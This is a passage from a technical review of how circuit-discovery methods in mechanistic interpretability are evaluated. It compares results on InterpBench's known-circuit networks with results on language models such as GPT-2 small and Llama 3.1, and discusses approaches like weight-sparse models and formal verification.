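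Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, look for circuits without using gradients or interventions. They run two competing answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", through the network, each on its own, and record the direction that separates them. They then look for components whose activity moves along that direction when the prompt changes. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this picked out heads in the same late layers as EAP-IG. Saurez and colleagues treat this agreement as evidence that their method recovers circuit structure, but EAP-IG can itself be wrong, and the two methods could share the same errors. A network with a known circuit would provide a more independent check, as long as it also had the geometry that the method depends on.

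### The worst-case argument

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis" because they argue that a method that fails on it will not give faithful results in the best language models either. The name is a little confusing because they treat the test networks as an easy case. If a method can't find one circuit in a tiny network, there seems little reason to trust it in a network that does thousands of things at once.

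This argument would be convincing if the small networks were easier in every way that matters to the method, but they may not be. Exhaustive edge patching is the clearest counterexample so far, because it failed on the known IOI circuit but found the most faithful circuits in the comparison on GPT-2 small. CMD is a fair test here because, if the argument is right, the method's circuits should be unfaithful.

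This counterexample is limited because GPT-2 small is far from a state-of-the-art model, and exhaustive patching did badly on Qwen 2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that running the method on fewer examples may have hurt it, but that should usually move an uninformative ranking towards 0.5, not far below it. Another possible cause is interchangeable edges, because each scores near zero when patched alone and could rank below false edges with small random effects. If so, the method has a real weakness, though it still found faithful circuits in GPT-2 small.

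Plain EAP is a second case. Anyone who applied the worst-case argument to its median AUROC of 0.000 in the original InterpBench evaluation would have rejected it. But it takes very little compute and was useful on the language models in MIB, where its CMD with corrupted activations ranged from 0.01 to 0.18, while random circuits scored around 0.7.

Training with SIIT might make networks unusually hard for gradient methods to analyze. The training loss depends on the output after an activation is fully replaced with its value from another input, but not on the outputs for activations in between. A network can therefore learn an output that changes sharply somewhere between the two values and hardly at all near either one. Swapping the activation would still change the output, but the gradient at the clean input would be close to zero. The very small gradients that Gupta and colleagues found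 are consistent with this, although an ordinary network trained for as long on such a simple task might have them too.

Later results suggest that SIIT alone probably does not make gradient methods fail, since EAP did far better on the SIIT network trained by Mueller and colleagues and in the rerun by Tan and colleagues. A direct test would measure the gradients in SIIT, IIT and ordinary networks with the same architecture and accuracy. If only the SIIT networks had small gradients, the strictness loss would be the likely cause. If all three had small gradients, the simplicity of the tasks and the length of training would be more likely causes.

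A narrower version of the worst-case argument is more defensible. If the cause of a method's failure on a small network also exists in language models, the method may fail there too, so the cause matters more than the score. Researchers have found two such causes, interchangeable components and saturated attention, in trained models. Missing a position-only edge in a compiled network is much less worrying if the corrupted inputs could not have revealed it.

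Success on a small model with a known circuit can justify trying a method on a larger model, but it does not justify trusting the circuits the method finds there. Information flow routes did as well as input-space EAP-IG on the known circuit, yet produced nearly useless circuits on several language-model tasks.

### What the test networks lack

Each InterpBench network performs only one task, so using any other valid input as the corrupted input will usually reveal the circuit. A language model uses the same components for many tasks, so the choice of corrupted input helps determine which computation the method measures. Mueller and colleagues describe IOI prompts in which a random name replaces one of the originals. The task then becomes choosing the correct name over a random one, rather than simply producing the correct name. They provide eight corrupted versions of each IOI prompt, and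 a method could find a different circuit with each.

Language models are also often wrong. Llama 3.1 answers 79% of the harder science questions correctly, whereas the main InterpBench networks were perfect on their validation data. A circuit for an unreliable behaviour may include parts that cause the errors, and a network that has learned its task perfectly is a poor test of whether a method can find such parts.

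Superposition is mostly absent as well, because a network with one simple task has few features to represent. Gupta and colleagues therefore didn't use InterpBench to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which try to separate overlapping features by rewriting activations as combinations of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. MIB could test them, but only by their effect on behaviour. Scores on networks without superposition would not have predicted how sparse autoencoders performed in one MIB test, which was to find where Llama 3.1 represents its answer to a multiple-choice question. Interventions on selected sparse-autoencoder features had the expected effect 80% of the time on average, compared with 86% for selected ordinary neurons and 94% for the directions that DAS found.

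Compiled networks lack normalisation layers, which can make one edge change the effect of another. Suppose two components write 3 and 4 to perpendicular directions of the residual stream. A simplified normalisation layer divides the stream by its length, which is 5, so the next component reads 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher ablates the first component, the stream's length falls to 4 and the next component reads 0 and 1. The second component's contribution grows by a quarter, although its output hasn't changed. In a compiled network, the contribution would have stayed at 4. Saurez and colleagues list sensitivity to this kind of non-linearity as a known weakness of gradient methods, and leave normalisation out of their method for simplicity.

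A method can do well on small networks but be impractical to run on large ones. Mueller and colleagues excluded methods that took more than a week, which ruled out exhaustive edge patching and optimal ablation for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and uniform gradient sampling exceeded their graphics card's 80 gigabytes of memory even with one example at a time. The number of candidate edges also grows much faster than the number of components, so the same AUROC can describe a readable circuit in a small network but an unreadable one in a large network. For example, a false positive rate of 1% means about 15 false edges in the largest InterpBench network, about 325 in GPT-2 small and nearly 39,000 in CodeLlama-13B.

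Language models differ from the test networks in all of these ways at once, so researchers cannot tell from these comparisons which difference caused a change in ranking. They could isolate each difference by adding one property at a time to a network with a known circuit, for example by training two SIIT networks that differ only in whether they have normalisation layers.

### Attempts to close the gap

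Putting several known circuits into one network, as Anders and Garriga-Alonso have begun to do, would address the lack of multiple tasks most directly. Gupta and colleagues also recommend this, partly because it would produce many new test cases without new programs. The 35 usable networks left after Tan and colleagues removed duplicates could be combined into 595 pairs. These pairs would show whether a method can find the same circuit when another one shares its components, but they would not be independent tests, since each circuit would appear in 34 of them.

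In such a network, a component outside one circuit may be essential to another, so the strictness loss can penalise its influence only on inputs for the task that shouldn't use it. Gupta and colleagues also suggest applying SIIT to subspaces instead of whole heads. This would allow two circuits to use different directions within one head, and would provide known subspaces against which to test methods such as DAS and sparse autoencoders.

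Another approach is to make a trained language model easier to understand. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. They then pruned each model to the parts it needed for a simple task, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. The circuits were much smaller than those from comparable dense models, and the researchers could explain some of them in detail.

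These models learned their own algorithms, which makes them more natural than SIIT networks in one important respect. But their circuits come from pruning and human interpretation, so they aren't guaranteed to be correct, and a method that finds a different circuit might be right. Like compiled networks, these models are also unrealistic in that most of their weights are zero.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang and colleagues also start with ordinarily trained transformers and try to recover the programs that small ones learned. A recovered program would be a more detailed reference than a list of heads, because a researcher could run it and compare its intermediate values with the network's. However, if pruning before recovery removes a redundant route, the program will lack that route too, and a discovery method that finds it will appear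 to be wrong. Such programs are best used alongside constructed circuits, to check whether the rankings of discovery methods change when the algorithm is learned instead of imposed.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad and colleagues (2026) use formal verification tools, which can prove statements about a neural network's output over a whole continuous region of inputs. Their algorithms look for circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout such a region, whereas ordinary tests check only a sample of inputs. They tested the algorithms on vision models, and such proofs are hard to scale to networks as large as language models.

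A proof of agreement also doesn't identify which mechanism the network uses. In the four-neuron XOR network, someone could prove that either pair of neurons works without the other, but each pair is only half of the circuit that was built. Verification can replace a sampled faithfulness score with a guarantee, but researchers still need a known circuit to check whether a method found the right mechanism.

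Sah's method could in principle put a known circuit inside a real language model, but the circuit would occupy extra dimensions, which would make it easy to find. Researchers could gradually move the circuit into directions the model already uses to see at what point each discovery method stops finding it.
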